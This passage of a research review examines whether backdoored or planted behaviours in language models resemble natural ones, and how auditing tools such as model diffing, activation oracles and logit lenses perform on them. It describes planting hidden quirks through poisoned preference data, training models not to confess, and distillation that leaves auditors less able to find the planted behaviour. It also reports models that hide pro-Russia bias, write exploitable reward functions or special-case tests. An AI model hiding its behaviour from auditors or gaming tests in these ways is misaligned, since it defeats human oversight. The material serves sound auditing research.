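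In the comments, several readers disputed the diagnosis. An AuditBench author said the team deliberately trained its models without reasoning, because it is harder to keep a model that reasons aloud from revealing its secret. For the Qwen models, the team wrote a new conversation format without the reasoning markers, which probably accounts for the broken blocks. The benchmark's main results also came from Llama models. Another commenter reported that training a reasoning model on answers without reasoning can damage it badly, and that one 32-billion-parameter model lost its ability to reason altogether. So the damage can be real, but in these cases it comes from training reasoning models without reasoning and need not affect planted models in general.

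A third commenter called most of the evidence quite weak. The commenter argued that perplexity on web text is a poor test of a model trained for conversation, which doesn't need to predict web pages well. The losses in general knowledge were very small, except in models trained to be poetic, funny or flattering, which one would not expect to answer exam questions plainly. One would also expect a model trained to adopt an eccentric character to follow precise instructions less well. The commenter found only one drop in instruction-following surprising, in a model trained simply to be good, and allowed that the loss of coherent preferences might point to something real.

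Most of these objections are persuasive. A test of general ability cannot distinguish damage from a planted character that interferes with the test. It would help to compare the planted models with models given the same amount of training on harmless data in their usual style, but the note does not do this. The preference result is harder to dismiss because it appeared in nearly every planted model and at several sizes. But it rests on one new measure in a short exploratory study. Among models without planted behaviours, that measure generally rises with capability, though not steadily among the most capable, and nobody has established how much harmless fine-tuning would lower it.

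The commenter describes the results as showing that the planted tendencies are more conspicuous than they should be in models meant for testing auditors. This criticism is milder than a claim of general damage, but it matters more for detection tools, and the leaked documents support it directly.

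## Evidence from installing the same behaviour in different ways

If a tool succeeds on planted models because of traces left by the planting, planting the same behaviour by another method should change the result. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting each of three behaviours in up to seven ways and running the same tools on every version. The tools' success depended heavily on the planting method, even among models that showed the behaviour about equally often.

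### Three behaviours and seven methods

The three behaviours are stating eight false claims about cake baking, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines when the subject is military. All the models started from versions of OLMo 2 or Gemma 3 with about 1 billion parameters.

For six of the methods, the researchers trained a finished model further on one of three kinds of data:

- Transcripts, for SFT, are conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour.
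- Documents, also for SFT, are invented texts that express the behaviour indirectly.
- Preference pairs, for DPO, contain a preferred answer with the behaviour and a rejected one without it.

They used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh method is integrated training. Three behaviours, two base models and seven methods make 42 models. Another 19 models come from repeating part of the training with reshuffled or differently generated data, for a total of 61.

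A model that shows a behaviour more often is probably easier to read, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the length of each run until the versions showed it at similar rates. They measured these rates on 435 relevant prompts per behaviour. For each behaviour and base model, the versions' rates were within 3 to 7 percentage points of one another. The cake models gave false advice in about 29% of their answers, the Italian food models favoured Italian food in about 12%, and the submarine models mentioned submarines in about 76%. The behaviours almost never appeared on 1,000 unrelated prompts.

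The match is less close than it sounds for Italian food, the rarest behaviour. The original OLMo model already favoured it in 3% of its answers, so planting added about 6 percentage points in the weakest model and nearly 12 in the strongest. The researchers also left the document-trained submarine models out of their main results, because an investigator could guess the behaviour without looking inside the model.

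### Integrated training

For integrated training, Szablewski and colleagues started with the version of OLMo from just before its DPO stage, altered or added a small share of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs, and reran the stage. For the Italian food models, they rewrote the preferred answers in about 1.2% of the pairs. For the submarine models, they added rewritten military examples from other datasets (1.8% of the mixture). For the cake models, they invented pairs that differed in a single false claim (2.4%).

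When more than 97% of the preference pairs have nothing to do with the planted behaviour, training is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice, since a developer's preference data could favour a habit that nobody had noticed. The unrelated pairs should also discourage the constant shift that uniform data produce.

However, integrated training differs from the other six methods in several ways. It starts from an earlier version of the model, dilutes the planted data at least 40 to 1 and usually uses a lower learning rate. If an integrated model is harder to read, we cannot tell from the experiment which of these differences is responsible. "Integrated" is also a loose description of the Gemma models. The researchers planted the behaviour in these models during an extra DPO stage, which they added to the finished model using OLMo's data.

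### Four ways of reading the models

By default, the researchers used model diffing. They compared each planted model's activations with those of its ancestor, the version from before the DPO stage, on material unrelated to the planted behaviour, and examined the difference in four ways.

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe in words what a set of activations contains. An AI investigator reads 250 such descriptions at a time and guesses the behaviour. The score is the share of guesses that judges accept.
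- For steering, another AI investigator compares steered and unsteered answers to unrelated requests, and a grader scores its guess from 1 to 5.
- For the logit lens, a judge picks out the relevant tokens among the top 100, and the score is their total probability.
- The Jacobian lens corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which ignores what the later layers would have done to a middle-layer activation. It first multiplies the activation by an averaged Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how small changes at that layer affect the last one. At the last layer the two lenses are identical.

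AI judges can be too generous, and some words turn up in any model's output. To estimate this noise, the researchers applied the judge for one behaviour to models with a different behaviour. The noise was at most about 6% for activation oracles, but many logit lens scores were no higher than the noise.

### How much the method mattered

Each figure in the table below is an OLMo model's highest logit lens score across the three layers tested.

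| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

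The submarine models mention submarines about equally often, but the score for unmixed transcripts is 20 times that for integrated training. The ranking also changes between behaviours. Training on documents produced the most readable cake models but the least readable Italian food model. A researcher who had tested the logit lens only on document-trained models would have judged it differently depending on which of these two behaviours they planted.

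Integrated training has the highest score in the Italian food column, so it does not look especially hard to read there. Szablewski and colleagues treat this as a counterexample to the general pattern. It may not be a strong counterexample, because the score comes from the middle layer, where the Italian food models are at or below the noise according to their appendix.

The pattern is clearer with activation oracles and steering, where the integrated version had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour on both base models. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time in integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

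Chance differences between training runs probably do not explain these gaps. The researchers trained the seven OLMo cake models two more times with the data in a different order, and the scores varied much less between runs than between methods. This is only partial evidence, because the cake models were generally hard to read, which left their scores less room to vary. Changing the base model had a larger effect. The methods ranked similarly on OLMo and Gemma for some combinations of tool and behaviour, but quite differently for others.

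The source of the training data also mattered. Szablewski and colleagues made a second set of submarine models from wholly invented preference data instead of rewritten real examples. The new models mentioned submarines about as often as the old ones but were generally harder to read, and the methods ranked in a different order. The researchers do not know which feature of the data caused these differences.

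### Distilled models

Integrated training requires a developer's original data and a full rerun of a training stage. Distillation is a less demanding alternative, in which a clean student model learns to imitate a planted teacher's answers to questions on the relevant subject. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students this way, always with OLMo teaching Gemma or the reverse. They again matched each student to its teacher in how often it showed the behaviour.

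| Models | Success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated models | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Students were on average about 2.5 times harder to read than directly trained models, and the other three tools gave similar results. Students whose teachers were trained on preference pairs were even harder to read than the integrated models, although they needed far less computation.

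One possible explanation is that planted models are easy to interpret partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student is not trained on those data, only on the teacher's answers, which contain the behaviour but otherwise read like the teacher's normal writing. If this explanation is right, it supports the suspicion that tools often detect the planting data and not the behaviour.

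Alternatively, learning from a different model's answers may change the student's general style, and this larger change could mask the planted one. A comparison using students and teachers of the same kind would help test this, but the experiment did not include one.

Another result suggests that distillation alone is not enough. Some of the teachers had no behaviour planted in their weights and were only told how to behave in the prompt. Activation oracles did particularly well on the students distilled from these teachers. However, the comparison is not clean, because these students showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts more often than other students did, and for some of them an investigator could guess the behaviour from ordinary answers.

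### Mixing in unrelated data

Mixing weakened the readable traces in the earlier experiments with the activation difference lens, but Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, mixing made the activation oracles much less successful in two, made them much more successful in two, and made little difference in four. However, the logit lens scores that rose above the noise tended to be lower for mixed models.

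The effect of mixing was just as inconsistent in the distilled models. Mixing lowered the oracles' success by 17.4 points for students of transcript-trained teachers, raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers, and made almost no difference for students of the other teachers.

The two sets of experiments may conflict less than they appear to. The earlier researchers kept the number of planted documents fixed, even where the planted belief weakened. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the strength of the behaviour fixed. For example, training their mixed OLMo cake model on preference pairs took about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, compared with about 2,700 for the unmixed one. Training harder to compensate for mixing may remove some of its benefit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because other mixed models needed no more planted examples than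 their unmixed counterparts.

### Reading a model without its ancestor

The high scores in these experiments depend on comparing the model with its earlier version. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the planted OLMo models alone, it never assigned relevant tokens even 0.1% of the probability, including for the submarine model that scored 68.7% with the comparison.

Activation oracles also did worse without the ancestor, and in some cases, such as the Italian food models, their scores no longer differed much between training methods. The planting method may therefore have more effect on how the model changes than on what an auditor can read from the finished model.

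Abilities that emerge in pretraining have no suitable earlier version of the model to compare against, so the relevant results are those obtained without a comparison model, and these are mostly poor.

The choice of prompts also matters. On prompts about general topics, sparse autoencoders gave a signal above the noise for only one of twelve Gemma models. They did so for all five submarine models when the prompts concerned military matters and the researchers compared each model with its ancestor. This is a serious limitation when searching for something dormant, because an auditor who doesn't already suspect the right subject can learn much less.

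### How realistic is integrated training?

Szablewski and colleagues changed only the DPO stage. They expect that the earlier a behaviour is planted in training, the harder it will be to detect, because its signal would become more entangled with everything else the model learns. This guess is reasonable and fits the theoretical argument about varied data, but nobody has tested it in these models.

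Integrated training also keeps one of the more artificial features of planting, the clean contrast within each altered pair. In the cake data, for example, the two answers differ only in the false claim. Such contrasts are rare in pretraining text, so integrated models are better stand-ins for habits that developers accidentally reward through their preference data than for abilities that pretraining produces.

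The behaviours are also simple habits, and the original OLMo model already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to the military prompts. The researchers used harmless quirks in place of behaviours such as deception, and they think models with 1 billion parameters are probably too small for anything much more sophisticated. Their results are good evidence that the method of planting can change what a tool finds, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be for a complex ability in a large model.

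### Are more natural models harder to read?

Integrated and distilled models seem more natural than ordinary planted models, and they are often harder to read. Wang and colleagues measured how natural planted models are, and their work makes it less clear that naturalness causes the difficulty. All eleven earlier projects they surveyed had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

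They propose to check a planted model against the original in three respects.

- The behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and disappear when the trigger is removed.
- The model should keep its general abilities. They measure these with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation.
- The model's reasoning and activations should look normal on unrelated material.

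To score the reasoning, they show an AI judge worked answers to school mathematics problems from both models and ask it which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right a fraction d of the time, the score is

min(2(1 − d), 1)

The score is a perfect 1 when the judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0.5 when the judge is right 75% of the time. For the activations, the score is 1 minus the share of Patchscope's tokens that are relevant to the planted behaviour.

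The activation scores suggest that these readable traces also depend on the method. In Wang and colleagues' measurements of the OLMo cake models, 22% to 25% of the tokens were relevant when the claims had been planted with documents, compared with close to zero for the other five methods. Among the document-trained models, the share was slightly higher with unrelated data mixed in than without it. So narrow fine-tuning does not always leave traces that this lens can read, though other tools may still succeed.

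### Retraining 80 models

Wang and colleagues then took 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained with SFT to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. They retrained each with DPO, using the same starting model and rule. The original 80 had dropped to 86% of the starting model's conversation score, and the judge identified their reasoning about 77% of the time. The judge's accuracy fell to between 53% and 58% for the retrained models. Both versions followed their rules with at least 95% accuracy.

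Nine methods of recovering the rules, most of them interpretability tools, were then tested. Surprisingly, the logit lens tended to improve more where retraining had restored more of a model's general ability. Changes in the four scores for ability and naturalness together explained 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the rule's depth explained. A circuit-tracing tool showed a weaker link that depended on individual models, and the other seven showed no reliable link.

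In one of these models, the rule depended mainly on a car's brand, and a BMW usually led to a "no". After retraining, the average rank of brand tokens in the logit lens output on those cases went from about 23 to about 8. Before retraining, an AI agent reading the output usually described a rule based only on price. Afterwards it usually included the brand, and the accuracy of its rules rose from 56% to 76%.

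Comparing the original 80 models only with one another would have been misleading. Those with better general abilities were easier for nearly every tool, but they were also easier for an agent that saw only ten of the model's decisions and nothing from inside it. The model's score on a knowledge test can't have helped that agent. Wang and colleagues traced the pattern to the rules, since a simple rule is easier to guess and also does less damage to the model's general abilities when researchers plant it. Comparing two versions of the same model with the same rule removes this problem.

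### The correlation with general ability

Wang and colleagues found a similar link in 19 of the OLMo models with cake, Italian food and submarine behaviours. They applied the logit lens to each planted model without using its ancestor. The lens's success had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the model's MMLU score, after adjusting for differences between the three behaviours. The correlations with conversation quality and natural reasoning were +0.61 and +0.58. The lens tended to work better on models that had kept more of their original abilities.

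This is a complication, but the evidence for it is weaker than a correlation of 0.76 suggests. The link did not appear for activation oracles, or for the logit lens when it used the comparison with the ancestor. Most of the correlation reflects a difference between DPO and SFT. A randomly chosen DPO model scored higher than a randomly chosen SFT model on MMLU 90% of the time and on the logit lens 96% of the time, so some other effect of DPO could explain both differences. The readings are also very faint, since the logit lens gives relevant tokens almost no probability without an ancestor.

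More natural models can be easier or harder to read, depending on the behaviour and the tool. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers medical questions, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. Among the models with this racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of it in those with better medical knowledge (+0.49). Among models that diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis too readily, those with better conversation quality showed less of their bias (−0.40).

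"Natural" also has a limited meaning in these experiments. The scores measure how close a planted model stays to its original, which is different from whether the planted structure resembles an ability that emerged by itself. The difference shows in a technique that Wang and colleagues recommend, which is to merge the planted model with the original:

W = W₀ + q(W₁ − W₀)

Here W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the planted ones, and q is a number between 0 and 1. In one model with a planted bias about patients' ages, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, and general performance moved closer to the original model's as q fell. But merging shrinks every weight change by the same factor, so it can make planted structure fainter without spreading it across more of the network or entangling it with other skills. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are only proxies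 for realism, and that researchers could optimize for them too much.

The criteria are still useful for ruling out bad test cases. They detect much of the damage that Arcadia Alignment complained about. They also reveal a drawback of mixing in ordinary conversations, which made the medical models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. The medical models had picked up the style of the added data, including its bullet points.

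### AuditBench

The AuditBench models of Sheshadri and colleagues are much larger, with 70 billion parameters in the main version, and some of their behaviours would be serious in a deployed system. One model secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another writes flawed reward functions that a system trained on them could exploit. The researchers planted each behaviour with either transcripts or documents, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

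Both methods of preventing confessions use answers from which an AI has removed the revealing parts. SFT trains the model to imitate these answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses separate good and bad examples, so it also trains the model to avoid the original confessions. The KTO models confessed less often.

An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was correct. Averaged over the tool sets, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with SFT against confessions and 22.2% of the time on transcript-trained models with KTO.

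The benefit of tools that use internal activations also depended on the training. On document-trained models with SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with SFT, they made almost no difference. With KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones, compared with ordinary conversation.

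For KTO, Sheshadri and colleagues froze the add-on weights that carried the planted behaviour, trained a second add-on to discourage confession, and summed the two. The lower success rate with KTO therefore need not mean that the planted structure is diffuse. The second add-on may interfere with the tools, or it may prevent the investigator from confirming a correct suspicion through conversation.

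The investigator also failed to use some good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The success rates therefore depend on the investigator's skill as well as on what the tools can detect.

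AuditBench is less controlled than the experiments on small models. Szablewski and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly do not match the strength of a behaviour across training methods, so some AuditBench models may be easier to audit simply because they show the behaviour more often. The transcripts and documents used for training also differed in content. Half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations, while all of the documents described tests of the fictional AI system. The benchmark is good evidence that auditing success varies with the whole training recipe, but it cannot isolate the effect of using documents.

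The best tool overall generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with SFT, which is unsurprising because those models learned from plain text. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of model best approximates the difficulty of auditing future systems. They also warn that even their hardest models are narrow fine-tunes, which may make them easier to audit than models whose behaviours emerged more diffusely.

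## Evidence from latent abilities and behaviours that nobody planted

The comparisons so far are between planted models. To test the claim that natural latent structure is more distributed and entangled, researchers have to look inside networks that acquired an ability or behaviour without anyone intending it. They have done this in only a few cases. In several of them, a simple linear change was enough to bring out the ability, which is unexpected if the claim is true.

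### Hidden capabilities in image generators

Park and colleagues trained their image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, but never on small blue ones. To bring out the missing combination, they changed the vector h that carries the instructions into the network:

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

Here h_blue is the part of h that lies along a direction for "blue", h_large is the equivalent for "large", and α and β set the strength of the change. The researchers also tried overprompting, their term for asking for a much purer blue than any in the training data. Both methods began to produce small blue circles at about the same point in training, regardless of the random initialization.

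After that point, the models seem to have lacked only a link between the instructions and the ability. The researchers took the part of the finished model that turns instructions into h and put it into earlier versions of the same model. In some runs, this let the earlier versions draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts, starting from about the point in training when the other two methods began to work.

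This ability was natural, latent and linearly accessible. But the experiment made linear access likely, because the model received colour and size as separate numbers and the researchers intervened on the instructions, close to the input. They also tried 16 combinations of α and β, and they knew what a correct picture would look like, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown ability wouldn't know what output to look for.

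A somewhat more realistic test used photographs of faces. The model never learned to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts, even after two million training steps, but changing its internal values made it draw them.

Park and colleagues also showed how entanglement can arise. They deleted the word "red" from some training prompts for red triangles, so the data no longer clearly separated shape from colour. As they deleted more, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. With half the prompts altered, overprompting still gave perfect accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In these models, the degree of entanglement depended on the data, and overprompting could still elicit the ability when entanglement was moderate.

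### A circuit that forms before it shows

Some networks memorize their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to do well on new ones, which researchers call grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times.

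They then worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an angle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it computes the sine and cosine of wa and wb, combines them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), and scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the right answer. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, which reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

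Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they went back to earlier versions of the network and measured the loss when they kept only those frequencies in its output. This loss began to fall long before the ordinary test loss did. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes and built the addition circuit between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorized answers, which let test accuracy jump. For thousands of passes, therefore, the network contained a partly built ability that its answers did not show. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a competition between two circuits that differ in how efficiently they use the weights.

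This natural circuit is sparse in directions but spread across most of the neurons. The network's answers depend on ten directions in a layer of 512 neurons. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing. Yet 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow one of the five frequencies. The circuit is also linearly readable, because projecting the activations onto each direction gives almost exactly the expected sine or cosine.

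This is a clear counterexample to the idea that natural structure is always diffuse. However, the network learned only one task, so the circuit had no other skills to become entangled with. Nanda and colleagues also found the frequencies by studying the finished network, so an auditor with only the version from pass 5,000 would not have known which directions to keep. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that the measures in their paper apply only to small networks on this one task.

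Park and colleagues contrast their result with grokking because the hidden ability they studied appeared suddenly even when they intervened on the network's internal values. The two abilities may develop differently, but they were also measured differently. In their study of grokking, Nanda and colleagues tracked a continuous loss through a known mechanism, whereas Park and colleagues scored finished pictures for being both small and blue. A partly developed ability could score close to zero on the picture test.

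### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Language models are a better test, since they have many skills that could share parts. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama-7B tracks objects. The model reads a list of what is in each of seven boxes, in the form "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and has to name the contents of one box. The researchers traced this skill to 72 attention heads in four groups. They mainly pass along the position of the right object in the list, and the last group uses that position to look up the object.

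They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat, fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat, fine-tuned on arithmetic with all weights free | 82% | 72% |

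Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. Arithmetic training had improved a skill it did not target, mostly through mechanisms that already existed. The full circuits in the two arithmetic models had grown to 175 heads, but these roughly contained the original 72, and the extra heads did the same jobs. When the researchers copied the outputs of the look-up heads from an arithmetic model into the original Llama, Llama's accuracy rose to the arithmetic model's level.

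Llama could already track objects fairly well, so only the improvement was latent. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning often adds a wrapper over an intact ability, and here nobody had designed the data so that a wrapper would be enough.

The circuit is more spread out than a simple gate, with dozens of heads working at several token positions. That count leaves out the feed-forward layers, which the researchers kept in place throughout. But the planted French trigger in the Gaperon models also relied on many heads, so the use of many heads alone does not distinguish natural structure from planted structure. The evidence covers one task and three fine-tuned models, and Prakash and colleagues say more of both are needed to know whether the pattern is typical.

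### Latent reasoning in base models

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Developers often turn one into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts math or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the base model could already reason but seldom did, its reasoning would be a large-scale example of a natural latent ability.

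Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones.

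Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern on 120 problems from the American contest AIME. A base model and its trained version both solved about 61% within 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The base model's answers were also more varied than the trained model's, so it would benefit more from guessing. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that their base model solved. They saw the same trend in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

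Zhang and colleagues also measured how little help the base model needed. They let it write its own answers, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Because the answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, the base model received roughly 250 tokens per answer from a model that had already learned to reason. More strikingly, making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the improvement without these insertions.

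Other fixed rules lowered accuracy. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at certain section breaks reduced accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. This suggests that the cue for using a natural ability can depend heavily on context, unlike a password that works wherever it appears.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning ability inside the base model. They used sparse autoencoders to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each type, they trained a steering vector to make the base model produce sentences of that type. The base model then wrote the answers, and wherever its next token differed from the reasoning model's, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to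 add.

On average, this steering recovered about 76% of the improvement for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four models trained by SFT on a stronger model's answers. The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models that were built from the same 32-billion-parameter base and reached almost the same accuracy on school mathematics problems. Steering recovered 94% of the improvement for the one trained by reinforcement learning and 32% for the one trained by SFT. In control tests on two of the reinforcement-learning models, steering along random directions made the base model worse, and choosing the type of sentence at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

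The steered model still relies on a reasoning model to decide when to act, so these experiments do not show that an auditor with only the base model could have elicited the ability. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for SFT may reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors. If the difference is real, it matters for planting, because most planted models learn by SFT, often from answers that another model wrote. Such training might create mechanisms that the base model lacked, while a natural latent ability uses existing ones. The planted habits are much simpler than mathematical reasoning, though, so they may not need new mechanisms.

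Earlier work found that trained steering vectors, each a single constant vector, can also match fully fine-tuned reasoning models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) builds on this finding and reports that adding one at any of many layers works about equally well. But the change spreads out as it passes through the network, and by the later layers it is nearly perpendicular to the vectors that work there. A natural ability may therefore be easy to switch on from one place without having a single direction that a probe could follow through the network.

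### How much reinforcement learning adds

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only draws on existing abilities. The researchers based their puzzles on an old browser game and wrote them in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in one family. After training, it solved all of them.

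Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on these puzzles because there were no successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also describes this general obstacle. To get around it, Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

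Even 12,800 failures cannot prove that an ability is absent, but they suggest an average success rate below about 0.03%. Two stages of training with a specially designed reward are also more than a small change. The model did already have some of the skills it needed, since partial credit only helps a model that sometimes passes a test. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) similarly summarizes the debate by saying that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can do, and that longer or staged training can go further, but the new strategies still draw on skills the base model has.

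So the two sides disagree less about ordinary training than about what special training can achieve. Reasoning that a base model sometimes produces on its own is a good example of a natural latent ability. The puzzle-solving is probably better described as a new skill that combines existing abilities.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describe a natural case that looks much more like the behaviours researchers plant. After a standard DPO stage on 378,341 preference pairs, OLMo 2 sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. In one example, the user asks for something hurtful to yell at one's parents, in "no more than 50 words". The model complied about 7% of the time when the request included the word limit and refused when it didn't. Before DPO, the model refused in both cases.

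The researchers did not know about this behaviour in advance. They took a sample of real users' prompts and, for each one, subtracted the average activations for the old model's answer from those for the new model's answer. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in a sample of the preference pairs. They then compared every prompt with every pair by cosine similarity, grouped the ones with similar patterns, and read through the groups. Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as more bold type and longer replies to "hello". Another group matched harmful prompts containing detailed instructions with mislabelled preference pairs, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

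The bad labels came from GPT-4o, which had scored answers written by twenty language models. To test whether the labels caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs, changed the top 30,000, and reran the DPO stage. With the original data, the harmful response rate on 120 test prompts was 7.6%.

| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Harmful responses after removing the pairs | Harmful responses after switching the labels |
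|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| An AI judge's ratings of toxicity | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Activation differences | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Switching the labels of the pairs that ranked highest by activation differences cut the behaviour by 78%, to 1.7%. Switching random labels cut it by about a third, to 5.0%, so the ranking's contribution is better estimated as the difference between those two rates. Once the behaviour was known, its cause could be traced without activations. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, choosing them with the AI judge, which just read the answers, reduced the behaviour to 3.5%, compared with 5.1% when they used activation differences. The activations were more important for discovering the behaviour.

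Many ordinary formatting instructions, rather than a password, can trigger this natural behaviour, and even then the model usually refuses. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the behaviour about 25% of the time, whereas a planted trigger typically works almost every time.

The researchers averaged the activation differences from 150 examples into one vector and added it to the activations of the model from before DPO. Harmful responses rose from zero to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction and barely changed on prompts without one. As with the planted Gemma backdoor, a constant vector reproduced a conditional behaviour, so the model presumably already had a mechanism for responding to the trigger.

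The case also supports integrated training as a planting method. Szablewski and colleagues needed to alter only a small share of this family's preference data, and in the natural case, removing 0.8% of the pairs more than halved the behaviour. However, the resemblance applies only to behaviours, not abilities, because OLMo 2 could presumably write insults before DPO and the bad labels made it more willing to do so.

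### Direct evidence on entanglement

The most direct test of entanglement would be to remove a natural latent ability from a finished network and measure the damage to ordinary skills. Removing any part of a network does some harm, so the test needs a comparison with removing a random part of the same size. None of the studies above did this in a language model. Prakash and colleagues, for example, kept their circuit and removed the other heads, but they measured only object tracking.

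Xiao and Aranguri came closest, because they tested general skills after each retraining. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs left accuracy on school mathematics at 73%, the same as before. Switching the labels lowered it to 68% and made the model refuse more harmless requests. Switching random labels did almost exactly the same damage, so the harm came from training on reversed preferences in general and is not evidence of entanglement. The ability to follow precise instructions did not suffer in either case, although it would be expected to share the most mechanisms with a behaviour triggered by formatting instructions.

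These results are only indirect evidence against strong entanglement. The researchers retrained the model from the version before DPO, which let it develop its ordinary skills without the harmful behaviour. The original model might still use some of the same components for both.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) provides better evidence of sharing. It uses the base model's activations to compute a direction for backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model reliably made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. The paper suggests that the direction represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently. If so, a probe on this direction in the base model would respond to the abstract concept whether or not the model was about to backtrack. Such entanglement makes probes unreliable. The finding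 does not contradict the results of Venhoff and colleagues, who trained their vectors specifically to change what the base model wrote and so could have found other directions.

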